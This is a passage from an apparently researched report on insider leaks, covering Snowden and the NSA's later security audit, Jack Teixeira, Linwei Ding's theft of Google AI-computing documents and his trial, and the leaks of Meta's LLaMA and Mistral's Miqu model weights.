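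Other documents make the NSA's denials look less complete. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* reports that Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, at first warned that releasing the email would not necessarily "prove him a liar". One NSA official would not fully guarantee that the searches had missed nothing. Colleagues told investigators that they had discussed the Constitution and internet privacy with Snowden. VICE News also reports that the agency had failed to disclose that he spoke in person to a compliance officer around the time of the email. The committee also describes a visit to a compliance trainer, but dates it to June 2012 and says he was upset about failing a test on surveillance rules. Both accounts may describe the same meeting. emptywheel's *NSA's Curious Goal Post Moving on Snowden's Complaints* (2016), a post on a national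 security blog, argues that the NSA responded to such questions by narrowing its denial to contact with its three most senior officials.

Snowden probably talked to colleagues about surveillance. In remarks quoted in BuzzFeed News' *9 Things We Learned About Edward Snowden During His Live Q&A*, he said that those he told were "deeply concerned to appalled" but unwilling to risk their jobs. None of them has publicly confirmed that he complained about a particular programme to someone with the power to act. He also argued that the law did not protect contractors who reported wrongdoing. The committee replied that a 1998 statute let contractors take complaints to Congress and that a Defense Department regulation forbade reprisals, but it conceded that the statute did not explicitly prohibit them.

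### How the agency found out

On 15 May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor at Booz Allen that he needed two weeks' unpaid leave for medical treatment. He flew to Hong Kong four days later. His leave ended on Friday 31 May, and the company began looking for him the following Monday. It reported him missing to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the Guardian published its first article. His absence prompted the search, some ten months after the downloads began.

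The insider-threat programmes that President Obama ordered after Manning's leak should have made Snowden's leak less likely. However, International Business Times UK's *Snowden Obtained Top Secret NSA Passwords Simply by Asking for Them* mentions an October 2013 report that the Hawaii site where he worked had failed to install the newest software for preventing leaks. The Pentagon's bases in Iraq had similarly lagged behind in protection against leaks.

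Newer software might well have missed him. The NSA was already logging a good deal, but its systems did not flag his traffic because bulk transfers were normal for an administrator. Software that looks for unusual behaviour compares people with their usual work or with their peers, and his usual work gave him cover. An alert on the use of download tools might have done better, since even an administrator would have had to explain why he was running Wget across other agencies' pages. Anyone who compared building records with job assignments could also have noticed his after-hours visits to his old desk.

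### What the NSA promised, and what inspectors found

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 measures. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, said that August that it would cut the number of system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work. Other measures required two people to be present for sensitive tasks, or a second proof of identity at login. The committee thought that relatively simple changes could have greatly reduced what Snowden took, or stopped him altogether. These included automatically detecting tools like Wget, disabling removable media on the computers of staff who did not need it, and requiring two people to control transfers to such media. Most staff could still have done their work with these changes in place.

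In 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40. Congress asked for an independent check, and auditors visited four sites in 2016 to examine seven measures concerned with privileged access. They set out their results that August in a classified report, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), and the public saw a redacted version only in 2017. The NSA had carried out two of the seven, partly carried out two more, and not effectively carried out the remaining three:

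| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New model of administration, with tiers of access | Done |
| Count of system administrators | Done, with privileges removed from users who did not need them |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
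| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |
| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved; numbers rose |
| Fewer people authorised to use removable media | Not achieved; numbers rose |

The NSA had trouble reducing the number of people with special privileges partly because it did not know how many there were. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the agency had tracked privileged users before the leak on a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had. A manual list of the people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In 2013, officials withdrew privileges from some users and made them reapply by email. They counted the resulting total as a reduction, but the auditors thought it should have been the starting point for one. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported from the same audit that the agency had "culled"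 its system administrators. Both accounts could be accurate if the first purge was real and new approvals later outpaced it.

The audit also shows how easily a reform that sounds relevant can miss the original problem. The two-person rule that the auditors checked covered server rooms, but Snowden had worked from an ordinary desk. Limits on who could use removable media were much more relevant to his method, yet the number of people authorised to use it kept growing.

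The NSA accepted the auditors' recommendations but defended its haste. Its technology director said the agency had acted tactically because the danger was urgent, and that nobody could eliminate insider risk. Both points are reasonable, and the NSA appeared to be safer than in 2013. But the House committee counted four of the 40 measures as unfinished in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools.

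### Jack Teixeira, 2023

A decade after Snowden, a much more junior technician named Jack Teixeira leaked Top Secret intelligence from a military base on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. He was a 21-year-old airman in the Air National Guard, a part-time reserve force, and helped maintain an intelligence unit's computer networks. Like Snowden, he held a high clearance because he looked after systems that carried secrets. His job gave him no reason to study the intelligence itself.

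From 2022 he shared classified information about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with a small group on Discord, a chat service. At first he typed out what he had read. Later he printed documents, took them home and posted photographs of them. Neither method required technical skill. The images spread to larger sites in early April 2023, and the FBI arrested him on 13 April. As with Manning and Snowden, the authorities looked for a leaker after the material had become public.

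Jack Teixeira kept his access even though his superiors had received far clearer warnings than Snowden's superiors had. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence and putting them in his pocket, and a supervisor told him to stop. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that his superiors ordered him to stop any "deep dives" into intelligence. In early 2023 someone again saw him reading material unrelated to his work.

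The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that some members of Teixeira's unit had known enough to alert security officials but chose not to, fearing an overreaction. Ferguson had described a similar reluctance among supervisors after Manning's leak. The inspector general thought a proper report would have shortened the leak by several months. He also criticised the unit for inviting technicians to intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered, which made it less clear who needed to know what. On night shifts Teixeira could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what staff printed.

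Teixeira's case is a fair test of the government-wide effort to detect insiders, but not of the NSA's own measures, because he worked for the Air Force. Controls on USB sticks and download tools would not have affected him, since he took notes and printed pages. Withdrawing his access in the autumn of 2022 would have, without any new technology.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act in March 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him that November to 15 years in prison. After a review in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the creation of a central office to oversee monitoring of users on classified networks. He also told commanders to plan for equipment that detects electronic devices in secure rooms, though that equipment would not have detected the paper that Teixeira carried out.

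## Linwei Ding and Google's AI chip documents, 2022–2026

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. Over the same year, he took a senior post at one Chinese start-up and began planning another. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. That August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts and sentenced him to just under a year in prison for the thefts. As of October 2026, both sides were appealing.

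The authorities learned of the leaks by Manning, Snowden and Teixeira because the material became public. Ding hoped to build a business and had no reason to publish what he took. Google discovered his main uploads about 19 months after they began, and only because someone outside the company told it about a presentation he had given in Beijing.

### An engineer in the data centres

Prosecutors set out their case in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced a shorter indictment from March 2024. The jury's verdict confirmed the thefts but not every detail alleged in the indictment. The Wire China, a news magazine about Chinese business, published the fullest account of the evidence at trial.

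Ding was born in China and moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He worked for two chip companies before Google hired him in 2019. As a mid-level engineer, he worked on clustering, which means linking thousands of chips so they can share a task too large for one chip. Companies need clustering to train large AI models.

Google authorised Ding to read confidential information about its supercomputing data centres, including the machines, the software that ran them and the AI models they supported. Outside hackers had to break into Google in 2009–2010, but Ding opened documents on the company's internal network under his own account.

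### What the documents described

The documents were not model weights. Nobody could have used them to run Gemini, Google's main AI model. They described the computers on which Google trains and runs such models, and prosecutors sorted the alleged trade secrets into seven categories:

| Category | What the documents covered |
|---|---|
| TPU chips | Instruction sets and internal specifications of the chip's four main components |
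| TPU machines and systems | Design, performance and operation |
| TPU software | Managing the chips, letting them communicate, and assigning groups of them to tasks |
| GPU machines and systems | Design, performance and operation |
| GPU software | Letting the chips communicate and assigning groups of them to tasks |
| Networking card | Specifications for a Google-designed chip component on the card |
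| Networking card software | Design of the software for fast data transfer |

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It also buys graphics processing units (GPUs), which are more widely used, from another company and builds them into its own machines. The networking card, which Google calls a SmartNIC, takes over some of the work of moving data between computers.

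At trial, prosecutors said that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents at issue. Both could be right, since a design document can save an engineer months of work even if it isn't a complete set of plans.

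Some of the documents were probably much more useful to Ding than others. In early 2023 he and a Chinese business partner planned a supercomputer that would preferably use Nvidia GPUs. Google's methods for connecting and managing GPUs would have been relevant to that plan, but the internal specifications of a TPU are much less useful to someone who isn't manufacturing one.

### Why the counts differ

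Published counts of what Ding took range from 500 to 14,000, mainly because they measure different things. The most complete count is the government's total of 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The Wire China gives matching figures and adds that the pages included 4,374 screenshots. The "more than 1,000 unique files" in the 2025 indictment are the same collection, given as a lower bound instead of an exact count.

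Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, which covered the sentencing in September 2026, gives a figure of more than 500 files. That figure probably dates from the early stage of the case. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the 2025 indictment expanded the original allegation.

Prosecutors claimed that only 105 of the documents, about one in twelve, were trade secrets. These make up the 2,425 pages, about a sixth of the total, that The Wire China reports as allegedly containing trade secrets. They also account for the "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Each of the seven categories became one count of theft, so a single count could cover many documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports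 that prosecutors told the jury about 14,000 files, but judging by the other accounts, they almost certainly meant pages.

### Copying during a job search

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies without much success. One turned him down for lack of experience in GPU research, and another thought his skills were too specific to Google's own systems. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, who ran Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up working on software that protects data while computers process it.

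Ding spoke to Yuan in May 2022. On 21 May he uploaded his first 129 files, and in June Rongshu formally offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then worth about $14,800. He accepted without telling Google.

| Period | Copying | Business in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploads nearly 600 documents, 55 of them later alleged to be trade secrets | Talks to Yuan and receives the job offer |
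| October 2022 to March 2023 | Periodic uploads continue across the year | Stays in China and joins Rongshu's meetings with investors |
| April to early May 2023 | Uploads the last alleged trade secrets by 17 April, and the last files on 2 May | Pitches to large investment firms, then leaves Rongshu |
| May to August 2023 | Uploads a video demonstration | Applies to the MiraclePlus start-up programme and wins a place |
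| September to November 2023 | None alleged | Seeks partners, including state-owned firms, and presents his company in Beijing |
| December 2023 | Uploads 66 more files and downloads the earlier collection to his own computer | Applies to a government talent programme in Shanghai |

Prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors in China asked for technical detail. There is some support for this, because Sinovation Ventures, one of the firms he and Yuan approached in April 2023, declined to invest and told them they needed to explain the implementation in more depth. But the match in dates is only circumstantial evidence, and prosecutors produced no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone.

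In the summer of 2022, Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal document library and invited him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding replied that he knew it completely but would rather discuss it in person. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding wrote that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Although employees generally keep the skills they learn at work, Ding was still working for Google and had already uploaded hundreds of its documents.

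After leaving Rongshu, Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He proposed to sell software that distributes work across thousands of AI chips, which was close to what he had worked on at Google. MiraclePlus, a firm that trains and funds start-ups, agreed to invest in exchange for 7% of Zhisuan. On 24 November 2023 Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing. One slide listed him among fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of AI chips. In a document from the same month, the company proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to China.

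### The route out

Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This took ordinary office skills, and it removed information, such as the author and the internal folder, that Google's monitoring software used to identify company documents. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, told the jury that this made the copying harder to detect.

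It is less clear how far Ding planned this. Prosecutors presented the copying as a way to bypass the monitoring. His lawyers said he was keeping personal notes to remember his work. He had used the same application since his first days at Google for everything from technical notes to a summary of a self-help book, which makes the defence's account of the copying somewhat plausible. But that account does not explain why he converted more than a thousand notes and moved them to a private account. Snowden had looked for a gap in the NSA's logging, whereas Ding's uploads stayed in Google's logs, and investigators later reconstructed them.

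### The badge and the false reference

Ding's deception was more elaborate than his copying. Before going to China in late 2023, he gave his employee badge to an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time. Security footage showed her doing so on 4, 6 and 8 December. The scans made it look as though he was working in his California office. She testified that he had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that employees quite often scanned badges for colleagues after Google began requiring them to return to the office. His request may therefore not have seemed unusual to her.

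Prosecutors said that Ding also misled MiraclePlus. The application asked for two professional references, and he named Aamer Mahmood, a Google vice-president who had never met him. According to prosecutors, Ding set up a false email account in Mahmood's name and used it to agree to a phone call with MiraclePlus. The next day he downloaded a voice-changing program. Nobody has established whether the call took place.

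Google's systems were supposed to raise an alert if an employee's badge and computer appeared in different places, and to limit network access automatically for staff travelling to China. Yet Google did not notice that Ding's badge was in use in California while his laptop was in China. He also uploaded the 66 files from China.

### How Google found out

Google's security staff noticed the 66 files in early December 2023, but the company let Ding off. Some of the files contained information about employees, and the staff suspected that he was planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed him by video on 8 December, while Ding was in China.

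Ding told Fuller that he had saved the files as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's non-public information, and Fuller closed the case. Ding did not mention the earlier uploads or his Chinese companies. After signing the statement, and less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, he downloaded the main collection to his personal computer.

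Google learned of Ding's Beijing presentation on about 29 December, a few days after he resigned, from a source whose identity isn't public. It suspended his network access, searched his activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Ding went to the office the next morning and deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop before Google locked it remotely. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

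Google's security staff said at trial that one monitoring system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day and another recorded six million uploads and downloads. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who studies Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that the company's handling of the insider threat had been "horrific". The volume of activity could reasonably explain why Google missed Ding's uploads in 2022, but it's a weaker explanation for missing them in December 2023, when an investigator already had Ding's name and a search of his history would have revealed them.

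Even a thorough search that December would have come seven months after Ding's last upload in the main series. To protect the documents, Google needed a control that worked during the uploads. It could have blocked all transfers from work laptops to personal cloud accounts, whatever the files contained, and most engineers could have worked under that rule. Ding might then have photographed his screen, but photographing 14,000 pages would have been slow and harder to describe as note-taking.

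### The documents that 160,000 people could open

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. A trade secret must be secret, its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it, and it must have economic value because others don't know it. The defence said Google failed this test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked an image of a cartoon as confidential. Google had also disclosed some of the technology in patents.

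Prosecutors pointed out that Google had staff sign confidentiality agreements and take security training, and that it logged their activity on its network. The indictment also alleged that Google restricted all seven categories of trade secret to employees whose duties related to them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the defence's figure, though it could still be true of documents outside the "many" the defence meant. Google did have some internal limits on access. Two days after he resigned, Ding tried to open a series of documents and the system blocked him from some of them.

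The jury convicted Ding on every count, and so accepted that at least some documents in each category were trade secrets. The verdict does not establish how many people could read them, because the law requires reasonable protection, which a company can provide through contracts and rules even if thousands of its staff have access. The number of readers matters much more for security than for the legal question. If one in 10,000 of those 160,000 people were willing to steal, Google would have 16 potential thieves. A foreign intelligence service looking for someone to bribe or threaten could choose from all 160,000.

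The defence's figure also means that Ding's job gave him no special access to many of these documents. His technical knowledge helped him choose what to copy, but a colleague in an unrelated department could have opened the same pages. SIPRNet, the network Manning copied from, had the same problem on a larger scale. Google also had a reason to give many employees access, because engineers build on each other's work. Design documents are therefore harder to confine than model weights, which few people need to read.

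Least privilege would have helped only in part. Ding's work on GPU software gave him good reason to read about GPU systems, so Google could not have withheld those documents without stopping him from doing his job. His need for the detailed specifications of TPU chips or the networking card is more doubtful, though The Wire China reports that he also worked on TPUs, which would justify at least some of that access.

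### The verdict

The trial opened on 12 January 2026 and lasted 11 days. The defence disputed the trade secrets and also argued that Ding had done nothing with them. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," Grant Fondo, one of his lawyers, told the jury. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents or opened them after uploading them.

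In August 2023, however, Ding uploaded a video to a personal account and made it available by link, and logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive viewed it. Prosecutors alleged that in the video Ding explained technology that Google had built. The video does not contradict Fondo's claim about the documents, but it suggests how Ding could have used Google's knowledge without handing over any files.

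On 29 January, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Jurors never heard that he had told FBI agents, in an interview after they searched his home, that he had only taken notes for his career. A judge had excluded the interview because the agents had not read him his rights.

Ding's nationality was an issue throughout the case. The Justice Department had ended its China Initiative in 2022, after a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. Prosecutors told the jury that it was no crime to start a company in China or to want China to succeed. But at a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent,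 Law360 reported.

### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. The indictment of February 2025 raised that to seven and added seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is a separate offence from those under the Espionage Act, the law used against Manning and Teixeira, which deals with national defence information. The two offences in Ding's case cover the same acts, and differ mainly in what the thief must have intended or known:

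| | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| Who benefits | The thief intends an economic benefit to anyone other than the owner | The thief intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Harm to the owner | The thief intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner | Prosecutors need not prove this |
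| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

An engineer who steals designs to enrich himself commits trade secret theft, even if his company is in China. He commits economic espionage only if he also means to help a foreign government or knows that he will. Before trial, Ding's lawyers tried to get the espionage charges dismissed because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Chhabria refused, ruling that the law did not require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore did not have to connect Ding to Chinese intelligence, but they did have to prove that he meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would.

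### The acquittal of August 2026

Each espionage count covered the same category of documents as a theft count, and the same period, June 2022 to April 2023. This was a problem for prosecutors, who had to prove that Ding, while he was uploading the documents, intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

Most of their evidence dated from autumn 2023. That November, Ding showed potential investors a presentation citing Chinese national policies on AI. He told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus also took part. An internal memo in December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. In his application to the Shanghai talent programme, which rewards people who bring expertise to China, he wrote that he would help the country reach an international level in computing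 infrastructure.

On 29 June 2026, Judge Chhabria refused to acquit Ding or order a new trial on the theft charges, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The judge left the charges involving the Chinese government for a later ruling.

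Prosecutors made two arguments to address the gap in dates. Casey Boome argued that a jury could reasonably find that Ding already planned in May 2022 to work with Chinese state bodies. Chhabria replied that he found it very hard to infer an intention in April from what Ding did in September or October. Molly Priedeman, another prosecutor, argued that Ding's download to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime. By then there was evidence that Ding wanted state customers. But Chhabria said that prosecutors had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Fondo said that prosecutors could have solved the problem with a few sentences at trial.

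On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element of the crime (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026). He found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He found only that the evidence suggested Ding intended, by late 2023, to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

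The judge also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Twelve days later, at sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The later description fits Ding's copying, which he kept up for a year. The earlier one fits his attempts to profit from the documents, since his pitches in early 2023 failed and he seems to have left the files unopened. In their commentary *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) take the ruling as a sign that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he intended to help a government.

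The ruling left the theft convictions standing. It means only that prosecutors failed to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government during the charged period. The judge did not find that Ding never had that intent, or decide whether the documents could have helped China if Zhisuan had succeeded.

### A sentence of just under a year

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for the seriousness of the crime. US sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, so such a low range suggests the court counted little or no measurable loss to Google.

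Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports it as $25,000.

Two leakers of government secrets received much longer sentences. Manning was sentenced to 35 years, though she served about seven, and Teixeira to 15. A company can't count on sentences that long to deter its staff from stealing documents about some of the world's most advanced AI computers, at least when prosecutors can't prove a benefit to a foreign state.

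### Appeals and sanctions

The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittals, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing against his conviction. The jury had already found him guilty of espionage, so an appeal court that disagreed with Chhabria could restore that verdict without a second trial.

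On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions block any property they hold under US jurisdiction and forbid nearly all transactions with them except the import of goods, according to the Treasury entries reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

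The government imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It applies to foreign companies and individuals that knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Officials do not have to prove an intent to help a foreign government, so they could act despite the August acquittal. The State Department accused Zhisuan of involvement in theft on or after 5 January 2023, a period that includes Ding's uploads that spring but not those of 2022. No court has tested this official finding. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge had acquitted him of it.

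## The LLaMA and Miqu leaks of AI model weights, 2023–2024

Ding took documents about the machines that train AI models, but in two cases from about the same time, the weights themselves became public. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on an anonymous message board. In January 2024 someone did the same with a model from the French company Mistral, and that model became known as Miqu. RAND cites press reports of these two cases to support its statement that developers had irreversibly lost control of one leading model, and arguably two.

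No public evidence suggests a break-in at either company. As far as anyone can tell, each leaker had a copy that the developer had shared with outsiders.

### Applying for LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in a post titled *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta said it wanted to help researchers who could not afford to train such a model. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories could apply for access through a link in the research paper, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed research but not commercial use.

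Meta sent LLaMA's weights to approved applicants, while Google and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only over the internet. Meta's vetting seems to have been light. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald, people gave Meta an email address and could download the model once the company had vetted them. The New York Times (2023) later reported that Meta had released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon received more than 100,000 requests.

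Meta's legal and policy teams had argued against the release, saying that people with bad intentions might get hold of the technology and that Meta would be blamed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted to put out a project quickly after the success of ChatGPT, and went ahead.

### One week later

By 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan had posted a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so no single company can shut it off. In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, machine learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante said he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official copy and found that they matched.

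The best evidence about the source comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the model. He published a transcript of his interview with The Verge under his username, shawwn (2023). While waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link. He concluded that Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had included it by accident. He used it to download LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second and was experimenting with the model within about half an hour.

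Presser told other people about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying everything to an online storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and changed his download script to use that copy.

He doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee, because the company was sending links to selected outsiders. He also thought Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its list. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. Neither account is an investigator's finding, and someone who had stolen the link from an approved researcher would have left the same trace. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin with The Verge, but said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could describe a recipient who broke the terms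 or an applicant who lied to get approval. Either would be an insider under the definition used here, and an approved recipient is by far the most likely source.

The leaker needed no hacking skill. Making a torrent is routine for people who share large files, and the link evidently worked for anyone who had it. Presser had no authorised access, but he could download the model from Meta's servers because an insider had exposed access that Meta had granted. The size of the weights gave little protection. At the speed Presser reported, a user could download nearly 400 gigabytes in half an hour over the fast connection Meta had provided for its approved researchers.

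### Takedown notices

Meta responded mainly by asserting copyright. On 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak, a firm acting for Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a repository belonging to Presser. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, which included copies made by other users. Meta also complained to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a Hugging Face staff member, invited Meta and the owner of the disputed page to discuss the claim in public.

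These notices made LLaMA harder to find on well-run sites, but they could not remove it from the computers of people who had already downloaded it or stop those people from sharing it by torrent. Analytics India Magazine reported that someone had submitted the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub as a suggestion for saving bandwidth.

People also quickly got the model running. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version. But Analytics India Magazine reported that the smallest version, which at first needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, soon ran on a single consumer graphics card. Presser found that Meta's sample code produced poor text, and fixed much of the problem by changing a few settings. A thief who copied a leading model today would need far more computing power,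 but LLaMA's users improved its performance without help from Meta.

Researchers at Stanford University built a chatbot from LLaMA and put it online. Stanford took it down after one of the researchers got it to produce racist material and instructions for disposing of a dead body. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA in the same way. In a letter to Zuckerberg that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

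There was little evidence of harm. After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had forecast waves of malicious use before, and that nobody seemed to have documented one. Three months later, the senators' examples of misuse included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. Biderman worried more about trust, and thought companies would share less if people did not respect their terms for sharing models.

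Meta became more open after the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company said its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, with weights that most people and businesses could download and use. The leak may have helped Meta, since Fortune (2024) reported that the first LLaMA caught on with developers afterward. A similar leak would probably have hurt Google or OpenAI much more, because their businesses depended on keeping their weights private.

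### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to them on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released, in most early tests, and that in one it beat every model except GPT-4. The instructions for using it matched Mistral's format, and some users guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes up less space and runs on cheaper machines.

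Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The arrangement had evidently given a customer's staff access to a copy of the weights.

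Mensch did not explain how Mistral knew who was responsible. The watermark, a hidden mark in the file that can show which copy it came from, is an obvious possibility. If so, it helped Mistral trace the leak but did not prevent the copying. Quantisation did not protect the model much either. Another user soon posted a version in a less compressed format, and Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist, expected people to fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes).

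Mistral does not seem to have tried very hard to get the model back. When VentureBeat reported the confirmation, the files were still on Hugging Face, where Mensch's account had left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". He had an interest in making the loss look small, but his reaction suggests that he did think it was small.

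RAND does not say which of the two leaks is the arguable one, though Miqu seems more likely. LLaMA was Meta's newest model and the most powerful language model the public could download at the time, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Mensch described Miqu as already out of date for Mistral, and the model's reputation was based on a few days of informal testing.

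### Why approved recipients count as insiders

The researchers who received LLaMA and the staff of Mistral's customer count as insiders because they had permission to hold the weights, even though they did not work for the companies that made the models. The leakers misused that permission. An approved researcher could have posted LLaMA even if Meta's internal network had been impenetrable.

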